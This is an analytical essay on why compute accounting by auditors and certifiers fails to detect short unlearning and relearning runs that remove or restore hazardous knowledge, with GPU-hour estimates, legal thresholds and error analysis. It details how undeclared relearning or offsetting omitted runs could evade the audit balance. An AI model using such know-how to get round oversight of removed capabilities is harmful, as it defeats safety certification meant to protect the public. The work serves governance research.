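# Why small fine-tuning runs escape detection by compute accounting

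## Compute accounting, unlearning runs and relearning runs

Compute accounting is a way of checking what an AI developer did by adding up how its chips were used. An auditor takes the developer's total chip capacity over some period and subtracts declared uses, idle time and capacity lost to faults and overheads. If little remains, the developer had little room for undeclared work. Policy researchers developed the method for very large training runs, which occupy thousands of chips for months.

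A certifier, an outside body that vouches for a model's safety, might hope to use compute accounting to check that a developer removed dangerous knowledge, such as how to make a pathogen more transmissible, from a model before releasing it. Removing the knowledge takes only a short training run, and so does restoring it. Neither run uses much compute compared with everything else a large developer does in the same week, so a total across all the developer's chips is a poor way to detect either one.

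### How a model gains, loses and regains knowledge

A language model is a very long list of numbers, called weights, and training means adjusting them. In pretraining, the long first stage, the developer runs an enormous amount of text through the model and adjusts the weights so that it predicts each next piece of text a little better. Most of a model's knowledge comes from this stage, including hazardous knowledge, because filters miss some hazardous text in a collection that large.

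Fine-tuning is further training of a finished model on a much smaller and more selective set of examples. Developers often use it to turn a text predictor into an assistant or to teach it a subject such as tax law. A full fine-tuning run may alter every weight. Low-rank adaptation (LoRA) instead freezes the original weights and trains a small add-on. For a large table of weights, the add-on consists of two narrow tables whose product has the same shape as the large one, and the model adds that product to the original. A table of 4,096 by 4,096 holds 16.8 million weights, while a rank-16 add-on has two tables of 4,096 by 16, which together hold about 131,000 weights, or less than 1% as many. Each training example must still pass through the whole model, so LoRA reduces arithmetic by much less than it reduces the number of trained weights. It mostly saves memory, so the run needs fewer chips.

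Unlearning is fine-tuning that aims to remove knowledge from a model. The trainer collects texts that represent this knowledge and adjusts the weights until the model performs badly on them, while using ordinary texts to preserve its other abilities. Pretraining a new model without the unwanted texts would be cleaner, but it would take about as much compute as pretraining the first one. Developers therefore prefer an unlearning run, which is a short training run on a model they already have.

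Unlearning often suppresses knowledge more than it erases it, so a little further training can restore that knowledge. A relearning run is any short training run after unlearning that has this effect, whether or not anyone intended it. For example, a developer that fine-tunes an unlearned model on harmless biology questions for a customer may unknowingly bring back some of the suppressed material.

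This is also why examining the finished model does not settle a removal claim. A model that answers badly on pathogens may have lost the knowledge, or it may be able to regain it after one short run. Passing a test is also weak evidence about weights that the developer retrained afterward. So the certifier also needs some history of the model, and chip records look like a natural place to find it.

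### Where compute accounting comes from

*Governing Through the Cloud* (Heim, Fist and colleagues, 2024) introduced the term "compute accounting". It examined what firms that rent out AI chips could tell a regulator about their customers. The American executive order then in force, since revoked, required developers to report training runs above 10<sup>26</sup> FLOP (floating-point operations, the arithmetic steps researchers count to measure training compute). A cloud provider does not see its customers' code, but it knows from billing how many chips each customer had and for how long. From this it can calculate what Heim and colleagues call a compute budget, the most arithmetic the customer could have done.

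They describe two ways to get there. The theoretical estimate multiplies the chips' peak speed by the hours of access and by an assumed utilization, the share of a chip's maximum arithmetic rate that it actually uses. The empirical estimate replaces the assumption with readings from the hardware, such as operation counters, memory traffic or power draw. (Utilization itself comes in two versions. Hardware utilization counts every operation the chip performs, while model utilization counts only those the model needs, so a chip that repeats its own work scores high on one and low on the other.)

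Either estimate gives an upper limit on the size of a customer's runs. If a customer's whole budget comes to less than 10<sup>26</sup> FLOP, then no single run of that customer's on those chips reached the reporting threshold, and the regulator can conclude this without knowing what the chips were doing. The limit rules out larger runs but doesn't show which smaller ones took place. Heim and colleagues accept this deliberately. Because they care about frontier-scale work, they propose filtering by size, which sets aside the vast majority of the jobs on a provider's machines. Most fine-tuning jobs are among those set aside.

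Scher and Thiergart (2024), in *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development*, applied the idea to the data centers of a state that has signed a treaty, rather than to cloud customers. The data center keeps a registry of what its chips did, and inspectors check it, partly by re-running some of the listed work. The data center then has to show that the leftover chip-hours (the residual) are too few for the violation they have in mind, a large training run. They call this last step "a non-trivial argument" for most ways of classifying chip activity.

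The fullest version for treaties is *Verifying International Agreements on AI*, a RAND working paper by Baker, Kulp and colleagues (2025). It draws on the existing literature and 18 expert interviews to set out six separate layers of verification, from security features inside chips to whistleblower programs. It covers the use of thousands of high-end AI chips over multiple months. In the researchers' example, a rule on 90% of a frontier model's training data would be in scope, but a rule on all of it might not be, because a developer could break it with a small amount of compute. They add that methods based on random sampling and approximation may struggle to distinguish a small violation from statistical noise. They consider the narrow scope partly a virtue because it keeps inspectors away from small clusters and consumer hardware.

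The United Nations' *Verification of Frontier AI* (2025) lists the amount and allocation of compute among the things inspectors could verify now or in the near future.

The most recent proposal comes from the AI Futures Project, a group that forecasts AI development and argues for slowing it. In *Verified Compute Allocation Disclosures as a Foundational Governance Tool*, Lifland (2026) asks AI companies to report regularly how they divide their compute, for example between AI research, safety research and serving customers. Outside auditors would verify the reports so that a company could prove it is holding back. Lifland extends the argument to safeguards: an auditor who checks a safeguard on the compute they can see also needs to know that the company has not switched it off on compute they cannot see. Quietly retraining an unlearned model would be one such case, although Lifland does not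 discuss it.

*Pacing AI via Compute Reallocation* (Dean and Larsen, 2026) describes how a company can account for its compute. The company logs every job in a database covering all its compute. Each entry records the job's GPU-hours (one GPU-hour is one AI chip in use for one hour) and, for research jobs, the owner, chip type, time window, code and datasets. The company converts chips of different makes into a common unit, such as the H100-equivalent, named after Nvidia's H100 chip. It classifies the jobs, estimates idle time and publishes each category's share of compute. In the paper's example, 64% goes to research that makes models more capable, 19% goes to customers, 7% is idle, and the rest goes to misuse monitoring and other research.

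A log like that would list an unlearning run as its own entry. The published disclosure would not, because it reports compute as shares of the total. The only individual projects it describes are perhaps 30 that do not advance capabilities, drawn at random in proportion to compute. A project that used a ten-thousandth of the compute for all such projects would have about a 0.3% chance of appearing.

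Even this would be a large step from current practice. Tom's Hardware's *Anthropic’s IPO filing shows most of its compute goes to R&D* (2026) reports that Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, spent about $8.9 billion on compute in the first half of 2026, less than a third of it on serving customers. The filing describes that compute as a single resource shared by all workloads. It gives the split in dollars but does not disclose how the company decides the split.

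"Compute accounting" is used in two related senses. Casper, Bailey and Schreier's *Practical Principles for AI Cost and Compute Accounting* proposes rules for counting the cost and compute of developing a particular model, so that companies cannot stay under a legal threshold by counting selectively. Here, it means an auditor's check of whether the known models and jobs explain all of a fleet's chip time.

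### Omitted runs and undeclared runs

Suppose a developer tells a certifier that it has removed certain knowledge from a model, and reports the unlearning run with its inputs, outputs and compute. The unlearning run is then a declared run. The developer's claim can still fail in two ways.

The developer may have skipped the declared unlearning run or not carried it out as described, for example by stopping early or using a different copy of the model from the one it released. This is an omitted run. Alternatively, the unlearning run may have taken place as reported, but a later, unreported run restored the knowledge. The later run is an undeclared run, and the kind that matters here is a relearning run. An auditor therefore has to check whether the declared unlearning run happened and whether anything afterwards undid it.

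Baker and colleagues aim to verify both that declared uses of compute are accurate and compliant and that no undeclared uses exist on known or hidden clusters. Lifland's auditors likewise check that the compute they can see follows the claimed allocation, and that the company uses no compute beyond what they can see. The audit perimeter is the set of chips whose use the auditor can see. A relearning run on rented chips outside the perimeter is not counted in any total for the chips inside it.

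A certifier needs to know both that the unlearning run happened and that no later run restored the knowledge, because either failure leaves users with the same dangerous model. Proof of the unlearning run describes the weights only on the day it finished, and proof that nothing restored the knowledge is worthless if the knowledge was never removed. Baker and colleagues make the general point that a party that wants to cheat will choose the check it is most likely to pass, so a whole regime is roughly as strong as its weakest part. A certifier who would catch 99 in 100 omitted unlearning runs but only 5 in 100 undeclared relearning runs has close to a 5% chance of catching a developer prepared to retrain.

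Confirming that an unlearning run took place is much easier than confirming that no relearning run did. In the first case, the auditor looks for one job with a stated time, place and size, and the developer has every reason to help. In the second, the auditor must rule out a job of unknown time and place on every chip in the perimeter, from the end of unlearning to release and then for as long as the developer keeps changing the model. Even an honest developer may be no help, because a team that restored the knowledge by accident would not know to report it.

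The ordinary procedure for both is reconciliation, which means matching each declared run to recorded jobs and each recorded job to a declaration. This reveals any declared run that never took place, and it reveals an undeclared run if the records show that run as a separate job. Whether they do depends on the metering granularity, the smallest unit of hardware and time for which the system keeps a separate reading. A meter that gives one figure per building per day will not separate out a three-hour job on eight chips.

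Small training runs are also hard to tell apart. Auditors can supplement compute totals with workload classification, which infers from measurements whether a chip is training a model, running one or doing something else. But unlearning runs, relearning runs and routine fine-tunes are all short training runs on the same kind of hardware, and they differ in their data and training objective. Heim and colleagues found that cloud providers largely cannot verify such details today without direct access to the customer's code or data. An auditor of the developer itself might get that access, which is one reason Dean and Larsen want datasets in the log.

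### The reference developer

A fixed example makes these quantities easier to judge. The reference developer is an imaginary company that owns the equivalent of 500,000 H100 chips and reports every two weeks, the interval that Dean and Larsen suggest. Two weeks are 336 hours, so its capacity per reporting period is 168 million GPU-hours.

The company is large, but its size is plausible. Tangermann reports in *OpenAI's Latest Thing It's Bragging About Is Actually Kind of Sad* that, according to an OpenAI memo, OpenAI had 1.9 gigawatts of computing capacity in 2025 and Anthropic had 1.4. If one H100 with its share of the server and cooling draws about 1.4 kilowatts, the reference developer needs 0.7 gigawatts, half of the figure for Anthropic. A real frontier company in late 2026 probably has a good deal more, so any one short run would take up a smaller share.

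Compute accounting is designed to find large runs, and unlearning and relearning runs are small. Heim and colleagues estimate that a run of 10<sup>26</sup> FLOP needs around 60,000 H100s for 90 days at 34% utilization. That is 130 million GPU-hours, more than three quarters of the reference developer's total capacity over two weeks. Their chip count looks high, since about 38,000 H100s would be enough at the rated speed of about 10<sup>15</sup> operations a second and the same utilization. Even that many would use about half of the two-week capacity. A company that left such a run out of its report would have a large amount of chip time to account for, even if it spread the run over three months.

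Suppose an unlearning run takes 1,000 GPU-hours. The reference developer's fleet does that much work in about seven seconds. Dean and Larsen think additional auditing measures could reduce the error in a company's disclosure to around 6%, even if the company tries to cheat. That would be accurate enough for their purpose, which is to confirm that a company has cut its capabilities research from about two thirds of its compute to a fifth. But for the reference developer, 6% is 10 million GPU-hours, enough for ten thousand such unlearning runs.

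## How much compute the runs use

The 1,000 GPU-hours in that example was a high estimate. The GPU-hours a run needs depend on the size of the model, the amount of training text and the speed of the chips, and unlearning and relearning need very little text compared with pretraining. Most published experiments use models with 1 billion to 8 billion weights, and at that scale a run usually takes between a few seconds and twenty hours on one chip. A similar run on the largest commercial models would take hundreds of GPU-hours.

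### From text to chip time

A language model reads text as tokens, which are words or pieces of words. For each token it reads, it uses every weight about once: it multiplies some number by the weight and adds the result to a running sum, which makes two operations per weight. Training then works backward through the model to find out how each weight contributed to the error. This backward pass takes about four operations per weight, two to carry the error signal to the layer before and two to work out the adjustment to the weight itself. Adding the two passes together gives the usual rule of thumb, in which "parameters" means the number of weights:

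training FLOP ≈ 6 × parameters × tokens

The token count includes every pass over the text, so a run that goes through the same text ten times counts it ten times. It also includes all the text the run uses, which for an unlearning run means both the text the model should forget and the ordinary text it should keep.

A run's chip time is its FLOP count divided by the chip's useful speed. An H100 is rated at about 10<sup>15</sup> operations a second, and at 40% model utilization it does about 4 × 10<sup>14</sup> useful ones. The estimates below use that speed unless otherwise noted. Heim and colleagues assumed 34% utilization, which would make each run take nearly a fifth longer.

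The formula is approximate, and some methods use more or less compute than it predicts. With LoRA, the chip can skip the adjustments for the frozen weights, which reduces the compute from about six operations per weight to about four. Many very large models are mixtures of experts, which send each token through only some of their weights, so only those weights count. Negative preference optimization (NPO), a common unlearning method, compares the model with a frozen copy of its earlier version. The copy must also process the text, which raises the total to about eight operations per weight. In *BLADE* (Toufikuzzaman, Mousavi and Lee, 2026), each forgetting step follows several repair steps on text that the model should keep. Short jobs also tend to use chips inefficiently, because loading a large model can take as long as training it. These effects can change an estimate severalfold, but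 a fleet's capacity is many thousands of times larger than what these runs use.

### Two worked cases

In case A, a developer fine-tunes a model of 70 billion parameters on 5 million tokens, roughly the length of forty novels. That takes 6 × 70 billion × 5 million, or 2.1 × 10<sup>18</sup> FLOP. One chip would finish in 5,250 seconds, using about 1.5 GPU-hours, and eight chips would finish in eleven minutes. The reference developer's whole fleet could do that much work in a hundredth of a second. The fleet has 168 million GPU-hours in a reporting period, so the run uses about 9 parts in a billion of its capacity.

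Case B trains a model with 1 trillion parameters on 100 million tokens, which takes 6 × 10<sup>20</sup> FLOP, or about 420 GPU-hours. At two bytes per weight, the model fills 2 terabytes, so the weights alone need 25 H100s with 80 gigabytes of memory each, and training needs several times more. On 256 chips, the run would last a little over an hour and a half. It would still use only about 2.5 parts in a million of the reference developer's capacity over two weeks, so about 4,000 such runs would use 1%.

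Both cases use plausible amounts of text. A training step is one adjustment of the model's weights after it reads a batch of examples, and a common batch in academic work is 16 passages of 2,048 tokens. At that batch size, case A's 5 million tokens make about 150 steps and case B's 100 million make about 3,000. *Deep Ignorance* (O'Brien, Casper and colleagues, 2025) reviews attempts to protect finished models against retraining and concludes that trainers can consistently undo these protections within several hundred steps. Case B is therefore on the long side for a relearning run.

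The same study provides a check on the formula. O'Brien and colleagues fine-tuned models of 6.9 billion parameters on 305 million tokens, for which the formula gives 1.3 × 10<sup>19</sup> FLOP and 8.8 GPU-hours. They report that their fine-tuning took about 17 hours on two H200 chips, which do arithmetic at the same speed as H100s. Maiwald, McNeill and colleagues (2026), in *The Effectiveness and Durability of Pretraining Data Filtering in Protein Language Models*, take the 17 hours to cover all four runs in the experiment and estimate that one run training every weight used close to 10 H200-hours, near the formula's 8.8. If each run instead took 17 hours, it would have used 34 GPU-hours, about four times the formula's estimate but still negligible compared with a fleet's compute.

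### Unlearning experiments

Much of the research uses TOFU, a benchmark of 4,000 question-and-answer pairs about fictional authors. Researchers train a model on the whole set, make it unlearn part of it, and compare the result with a model that never saw that part. *Spectral Unlearning* (Choi, Kim and colleagues, 2026) removed up to a tenth of the pairs from models of 1 billion and 3 billion parameters, in ten passes through the data. If a pair is about 100 tokens long and training uses equal amounts of text to keep and text to forget, the largest run processes 800,000 tokens. That takes 1.4 × 10<sup>16</sup> FLOP, or 36 seconds on one chip.

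The short run was enough for unlearning, at least as the benchmark measures it. Choi and colleagues combine forgetting, privacy and remaining ability into one score between 0 and 1. The 3-billion-parameter model scored 0.08 before unlearning and 0.73 after the best version of it, compared with 0.74 for a model never trained on the removed pairs.

The usual test for hazardous knowledge is WMDP, a set of four-way multiple-choice questions on biology, cybersecurity and chemistry used as a proxy for weapons knowledge. Random guessing scores about 25%. In *Beyond forgetting*, Dang, Nguyen and colleagues (2026) lowered a 7-billion-parameter model's score on the biology and cybersecurity questions from 54.4% to 25.6%, while its score on a broad test of general knowledge fell only from 58.4% to 55.9%. The collection of biology papers that goes with WMDP is much larger than the TOFU set. O'Brien and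 colleagues went through it twice, using 305 million tokens in total, so it holds about 150 million. For a 7-billion-parameter model, an unlearning run that made one pass through the collection would take about 4.4 GPU-hours.

Toufikuzzaman and colleagues use LoRA to train about 0.2% of a 7-billion-parameter model's weights, which reduces the arithmetic by much less than that figure suggests. They note that requests to remove knowledge continue for as long as a model is in use, and they test four successive removals on the same model. A developer who handles requests this way produces a series of short runs, and a certifier would need to account for each one.

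### Relearning experiments

Hu, Fu and colleagues (2024) showed in *Unlearning or Obfuscating?* that small amounts of loosely related text can reverse unlearning in models of up to 8 billion parameters. In one experiment they had a small model unlearn 200 TOFU pairs, then trained it briefly on some of them, leaving out any that contained the keywords they later tested. Where the unlearning had been shallow, the model produced the missing keyword in more than 70% of tests. Recovery was weaker after deeper unlearning and when the relearning went past 40 steps. For a model that small, a single pass over all 200 pairs would take less than a second on one chip.

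Later work has repeated the finding on larger sets. *Unlearning Isn't Deletion* (Xu, Yue and colleagues, 2026) tested six unlearning methods on a 6-billion-parameter model that originally scored 78.9% on the material to be removed. After unlearning, the model was trained on the removed set for one more pass, which brought its score to about 77% for two of the methods. Relearning therefore took no more compute than one pass of unlearning, and training a model of this size takes about 90 seconds of chip time per million tokens.

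*LLM Unlearning Evaluation with TRIAGE* (2026) reports relearning attempts on 11 versions of an 8-billion-parameter model. Accuracy on WMDP rose by 27 percentage points for a version unlearned with RMU, a method that scrambles the model's internal representation of the unwanted text, and by 30 for a variant of RMU. These gains are about as large as the entire drop that Dang and colleagues achieved on their model. The paper describes its relearning budget as modest. Fine-tuning an 8-billion-parameter model on a million tokens takes one chip two minutes.

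*Probe-Geometry Alignment* (2026) reports an extreme result from a study of one planted secret in a small test model. When the researchers trained the edited model on the secret itself, the secret returned in one to three steps, depending on which part of the model they had edited. The unedited model took two steps. This finding has limited bearing on compute accounting, since training a model directly on a fact will teach it that fact whether or not it once knew it. It does show how little training may separate a model that passes a test from one that fails it.

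Researchers disagree about how closely fine-tuning text must resemble the forgotten text to bring it back. A certifier needs to know this because it determines how often relearning happens by accident. In *Probe-Geometry Alignment*, 50 steps of training on background text from the same domain brought back almost nothing. But *Rethinking Benign Relearning* (2026) reports that unlearned models tend to recover forgotten content after fine-tuning on harmless text that does not contain it, and its subtitle attributes much of this to syntax. O'Brien and colleagues found that circuit breaking, which trains a finished model to scramble its own processing of harmful material, also quickly stopped working when they trained the protected models on ordinary encyclopedia text.

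Those results come from different models, methods and measures, so they do not show how common accidental relearning would be at an AI company, but they do indicate the scale of the problem. A routine fine-tune of 305 million tokens on a 6.9-billion-parameter model uses about 9 GPU-hours, and a frontier company may run a great many jobs of that size or larger in two weeks.

### When relearning recovers little

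Some models resist relearning, but in a few of these cases the resistance is worthless because unlearning badly damaged the whole model. In *LLM Unlearning Evaluation with TRIAGE*, the versions that recovered least had already collapsed in their general behavior. Xu and colleagues found the same pattern when they sent a model up to 100 removal requests in a row. Under the harsher settings, the model lost both the target knowledge and its other abilities, and relearning restored neither. They also found one case of "seemingly irreversible" removal that left the rest of the model intact, but they describe this outcome as exceptionally hard to reach.

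Choi and colleagues report a kind of resistance that takes less compute. They took models that had unlearned 400 TOFU pairs and retrained them on 40 of those pairs. With RMU and a standard optimizer, the forgotten answers came back sharply. With NPO and the optimizer they propose, which adjusts each weight matrix as a whole instead of each weight separately, the model stayed close to one that had never seen the pairs. This resistance took little or no extra compute, since the unlearning run made ten passes over the data either way. But retraining on 40 pairs is a weak test. One pass over them takes a 3-billion-parameter model about a fifth of a second, and the experiment can't show what would happen after an hour of relearning.

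Leaving dangerous knowledge out of a model's pretraining data has resisted fine-tuning better than any other safeguard so far. O'Brien and colleagues removed biology text relevant to biological threats from the pretraining data of their 6.9-billion-parameter models. Over 10,000 steps of training on the missing material, the filtered models learned it much more slowly than models with other protections recovered it. Training on encyclopedia text did not bring the knowledge back at all. They report that the filtered models resisted more than ten times as much fine-tuning as models with post-training protections. But Maiwald and colleagues, who cite the same experiment as showing that recovery takes up to 305 million tokens, conclude that undoing the safeguard costs under $100 at current prices.

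They measured the compute needed for recovery more carefully in their own experiment. They trained protein language models, which learn from sequences of amino acids instead of words, on data without viral proteins. Then they fine-tuned these models on the missing sequences until they matched models trained on the full data. The 3-billion-parameter model needed 14 to 24 × 10<sup>18</sup> FLOP, which they estimate as 12 to 20 H100-hours at 34% utilization, or $47 to $79. The 650-million-parameter model needed about 4 to 5 × 10<sup>18</sup> FLOP, and the smallest models had recovered by the first check. Fine-tuning made the models slightly worse on other proteins, but by far less than it improved them on viral ones.

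The compute needed for recovery therefore rises with model size, and Maiwald and colleagues suggest it could become an obstacle for much larger models. As a crude extrapolation, if compute rose in proportion to parameters, a trillion-parameter model would need about 333 times as much as the 3-billion-parameter one, or 3,200 to 5,600 GPU-hours. The true figure could be considerably higher, because compute grew faster than that between 150 million and 650 million parameters. Protein models may also be a poor guide to language models. Even so, 5,600 GPU-hours is about 33 parts in a million of the reference developer's capacity, and this estimate is for a model that never learned the material. Relearning after ordinary unlearning should take much less compute.

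Knowledge filtered out of a model's training data may also return during ordinary training. In *General progress substitutes for specific training data in language models* (2026), researchers removed code in the programming language Rust from the training data of a 7-billion-parameter model. Of the Rust programs it wrote, 17.6% compiled, compared with 44.7% for an unfiltered model. The researchers then trained both models on the same 500 million tokens of unfiltered text, which brought the rates to 37.4% and 41.1%, a difference that could be chance. Only about one token in 450 of that text is Rust, so the filtered model caught up after reading a little over a million tokens of Rust. The continued training used about 15 GPU-hours, and a developer might resume general training on unfiltered data for reasons unrelated to Rust.

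### Larger runs

Some ways of removing or restoring knowledge take much more compute, and an auditor has a better chance of noticing those in a total.

Of these runs, retraining on filtered data uses the most compute. O'Brien and colleagues pretrained each of their models on 550 billion tokens, which takes 2.3 × 10<sup>22</sup> FLOP by the formula, or about 16,000 GPU-hours. This is about 1,800 times the compute of the relearning run they tested against those models. Repeating a frontier pretraining run of 10<sup>26</sup> FLOP would take about 69 million GPU-hours at the speed assumed here.

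Filtering the training data also uses compute, but how much depends on whether it is measured in FLOP or chip time. O'Brien and colleagues estimate that their filter used 0.83% as many FLOP as training a model, which would be about 130 GPU-hours. They also report that the filtering took around a day and a half on 80 H100s, or nearly 2,900 GPU-hours. The AI chips may have sat idle for much of that time, because part of the filter was a keyword search, which runs on ordinary processors. An auditor who counted the hours that chips were occupied would record a filtering job more than twenty times larger than an auditor who counted FLOP.

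A developer can also remove knowledge during pretraining without a separate filtering run. *Beyond Data Filtering* (2025) describes a method that steers biology knowledge into a small part of the model's weights, which the developer then deletes. The resulting model had the general knowledge of an ordinary model trained with 5% less compute, and roughly the biology knowledge of one trained with 99% less. On a run of 10<sup>26</sup> FLOP, 5% is about 3.5 million GPU-hours. But a certifier would find no short unlearning run, because the work is spread throughout pretraining and the deletion takes almost no compute.

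Distillation uses more compute than a short fine-tune and less than full retraining. The developer first suppresses the knowledge in an existing model (the teacher), then trains a new model (the student) from scratch to imitate it. Because the teacher's outputs no longer contain the knowledge, the student has less hidden knowledge for an attacker to recover. O'Brien and colleagues mention an earlier proof of concept that used models of up to 500 million parameters and attacked them with at most 500 steps of fine-tuning. Training the student takes six operations per weight for each token, and running the teacher on the same text adds two. If both had 70 billion parameters and the student trained on a trillion tokens, the run would need 5.6 × 10<sup>23</sup> FLOP and about 390,000 GPU-hours. That would be 0.23% of the reference developer's capacity, which is large for a removal run but still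 less than the 6% error that Dean and Larsen hope to reach for a company's disclosure.

Searching for good settings multiplies the compute a small run needs. Xu and colleagues tried four learning rates with each of six methods, for a total of 24 unlearning runs on one model before any relearning. Choi and colleagues found that the best learning rate depends on the model's size, the amount of text to forget and the method, so a developer can't simply reuse an old one. Trying 100 settings on case B would take about 42,000 GPU-hours, or 0.025% of capacity. The search could help a certifier distinguish an honest removal, which leaves a cluster of trial runs and tests around the declared run, from an accidental relearning run, which doesn't.

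Some developers also put models through long stretches of reinforcement learning after pretraining. The model attempts tasks, a grader scores the attempts, and the trainer adjusts the weights to favor the better ones. Generating the attempts often takes more compute than adjusting the weights. A reinforcement-learning run a tenth as large as a pretraining run of 10<sup>26</sup> FLOP would need about 7 million GPU-hours, or 4% of the reference developer's GPU-hours over two weeks. If a developer left out a run of that size, the omission might well show up in the fleet total, depending on that total's error. A declared run of that size after unlearning is a harder problem, because the auditor can confirm that it took place and how much compute it used, but can't tell from this whether the tasks brought back any of the removed knowledge.

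### Legal compute thresholds

Laws that use training compute to decide which models need oversight set thresholds far above what these runs use. Article 51 of the EU's AI Act presumes that a general-purpose model has "high-impact capabilities", which bring extra duties, when its cumulative training compute exceeds 10<sup>25</sup> FLOP. Case B uses about a 17,000th of that. Under Recital 111, the total includes activities "intended to enhance the capabilities of the model" before deployment, such as pretraining, synthetic data generation and fine-tuning. An unlearning run is meant to reduce a capability, so on a literal reading it might not count toward the total.

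In July 2025 the European Commission published guidelines on who counts as the provider of a general-purpose model. As an indicative rule, a company that modifies someone else's model becomes a provider when the modification uses more than a third of the compute that went into training the original. If the company can't find out that figure, the threshold is a third of 10<sup>25</sup> FLOP for a model with systemic risk and a third of 10<sup>23</sup> FLOP for other general-purpose models.

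A relearning run uses far less than a third of the model's pretraining compute. The run that O'Brien and colleagues tested used about an 1,800th. Even the more compute-intensive recovery of the 3-billion-parameter protein model took at most 0.4%. A company could download a model whose developer had removed hazardous knowledge, restore that knowledge, and remain far below the point at which the guidelines treat it as a provider, though other rules might still apply. The guidelines treat the original developer's later changes as part of the same model's life cycle, so its own unlearning and relearning runs do not create a new model either.

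California's SB 53, signed in September 2025, uses a threshold of 10<sup>26</sup> operations to define a frontier model. The count explicitly includes the original training run and any later fine-tuning, reinforcement learning or other material modification the developer makes to an earlier model. This stops a company from escaping the law by treating a large fine-tune as a separate project. It has very little effect on small runs, since adding case B to a model already at 10<sup>26</sup> operations raises the total by six parts in a million.

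The table puts the runs and thresholds on one scale, using 4 × 10<sup>14</sup> useful FLOP per second and the reference developer's capacity over two weeks.

| Run or threshold | FLOP | GPU-hours | Parts per million of capacity |
|---|---|---|---|
| Case A | 2.1 × 10<sup>18</sup> | 1.5 | 0.009 |
| Relearning run of O'Brien and colleagues | 1.3 × 10<sup>19</sup> | 8.8 | 0.05 |
| Case B | 6 × 10<sup>20</sup> | 420 | 2.5 |
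| Filtered pretraining by O'Brien and colleagues | 2.3 × 10<sup>22</sup> | 16,000 | 94 |
| 100 trials of case B | 6 × 10<sup>22</sup> | 42,000 | 250 |
| Distillation example | 5.6 × 10<sup>23</sup> | 390,000 | 2,300 |
| EU modifier rule, systemic-risk model of unknown compute | 3.3 × 10<sup>24</sup> | 2.3 million | 14,000 |
| EU AI Act threshold | 10<sup>25</sup> | 6.9 million | 41,000 |
| SB 53 threshold | 10<sup>26</sup> | 69 million | 410,000 |

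Lowering the thresholds would not help much. A limit low enough to include case A would also cover an enormous number of ordinary fine-tunes, and even that limit would be hard to apply because runs can be split between cloud providers. SB 53 has a more promising provision that does not depend on compute. It requires a frontier developer to publish a transparency report when it deploys a "substantially modified version" of an existing frontier model, and the largest developers must explain how they decide that a model has changed enough to need one. A developer could decide that any training after a safety removal meets that test, even if the run took only 1.5 GPU-hours.

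## The fleet-wide compute balance and its error

A run far below every legal threshold still uses chip time. If an auditor knew exactly how a developer had used its whole fleet, even case A, the 1.5 GPU-hour fine-tune, would show up as an unexplained remainder. But every figure in the account has some error, and that error determines how large a run must be before an auditor can detect it from the remainder.

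### The balance

The account of a fleet over one reporting period is a subtraction:

residual = capacity − declared uses − idle time − losses

Capacity is the number of chips multiplied by the hours in the period. Declared uses are the chip time of every job the developer reports, including training, research and serving customers. Idle time covers chips that are switched off or waiting. Losses are hours in which a job held its chips without making progress, mostly because a failure forced it to restart. With perfect figures, an honest developer's residual would be zero.

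An undeclared run raises the residual, because the chips did work that nobody reported. A declared run that never took place lowers it, because the account subtracts the same hours twice, once as the run and once as idle time. If a developer skipped a declared unlearning run of 420 GPU-hours and carried out an undeclared relearning run of the same size, the residual would be zero.

The subtraction is a real test only if at least one of its terms is independent of the developer's job log. If all four come from the log, the residual is zero whatever the chips were doing, because the log treats any hour not assigned to a job as idle. An auditor could get an independent figure from a chip count during an inspection, an electricity meter reading, or the chip time of a declared job measured by rerunning part of it. These figures are less precise than the log and cause most of the error in the balance.

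### How the errors combine

The usual measure of an estimate's error is its standard deviation. If errors follow the bell curve, an estimate lands within one standard deviation of the truth about two times in three. When the errors in the four terms are independent, their squares add:

σ<sub>residual</sub> = √(σ<sub>capacity</sub>² + σ<sub>declared</sub>² + σ<sub>idle</sub>² + σ<sub>losses</sub>²)

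The table applies this to the reference developer. The error percentages are assumptions, and fairly generous ones.

| Term | Million GPU-hours | Assumed error | Standard deviation, million GPU-hours |
|---|---|---|---|
| Capacity | 168 | 0.5% | 0.84 |
| Declared uses | 134.4 | 0.75% | 1.01 |
| Idle time | 11.8 | 5% | 0.59 |
| Losses | 21.8 | 4% | 0.87 |
| Residual | 0 | | 1.68 |

The residual's standard deviation is 1.68 million GPU-hours, or 1% of capacity. Even if the auditor knew the capacity exactly, the standard deviation would fall only to 1.46 million. Although the residual itself is zero, its error is as large as the errors of the big numbers used to calculate it.

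The formula assumes that the errors are independent, which matters even more within each term. Random errors shrink relative to the total as an auditor adds up more jobs. *Revisiting reliability in large scale machine learning research clusters* reports that a cluster of 16,000 chips received an average of 7,200 jobs a day, or about 100,000 in two weeks. Suppose the reference developer ran that many jobs of equal size, and the auditor misjudged the chip time of each by 10%, sometimes too high and sometimes too low. The errors would mostly cancel, leaving 0.03% of the total. That is still 42,000 GPU-hours, a hundred times the 420 GPU-hours used in case B, the run on a trillion-parameter model.

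A systematic error affects every job in the same direction, so adding jobs does not reduce it. If the auditor's method understated all chip times by 2%, the total would be 2% too low, which is 2.7 million GPU-hours here. Weather can cause such an error. Tom's Hardware's *Faulty Nvidia H100 GPUs and HBM3 memory caused half of the failures* reports that midday heat alone changed training speed by 1% to 2% when Meta trained Llama 3 on 16,384 chips in 2024. Chips in one building warm up together, so an auditor who calibrated on a cool morning would misjudge all of them.

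### The smallest run the balance can show

An auditor has to decide how large a residual should trigger an investigation. With a threshold of zero, the auditor would investigate half of all honest developers. To limit false alarms to 5%, the auditor sets the threshold 1.645 standard deviations above zero, since 5% of the area under a bell curve lies beyond that point.

An undeclared run shifts the curve up by the size of the run. If the run is exactly as large as the threshold, the residual will exceed the threshold only half the time, because errors push it down as often as up. To be caught 95% of the time, the run must be another 1.645 standard deviations larger. The smallest run that the balance catches 95% of the time, at a 5% false alarm rate, is therefore 3.29 standard deviations, usually rounded to 3.3.

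For the reference developer, with a standard deviation of 1% of capacity, that is about 5.5 million GPU-hours, or roughly 8 × 10<sup>24</sup> FLOP. This is enough compute to occupy 16,000 chips continuously for the full two weeks, or to cover 13,000 runs the size of case B.

The alarm sometimes sounds during smaller runs, but by chance. Case B raises the probability of an alarm only from 5% to about 5.003%. To detect case B 95% of the time, the auditor would need an error with a standard deviation of 128 GPU-hours, less than a millionth of capacity. No plausible improvement to the four terms would reduce the fleet-wide error that far.

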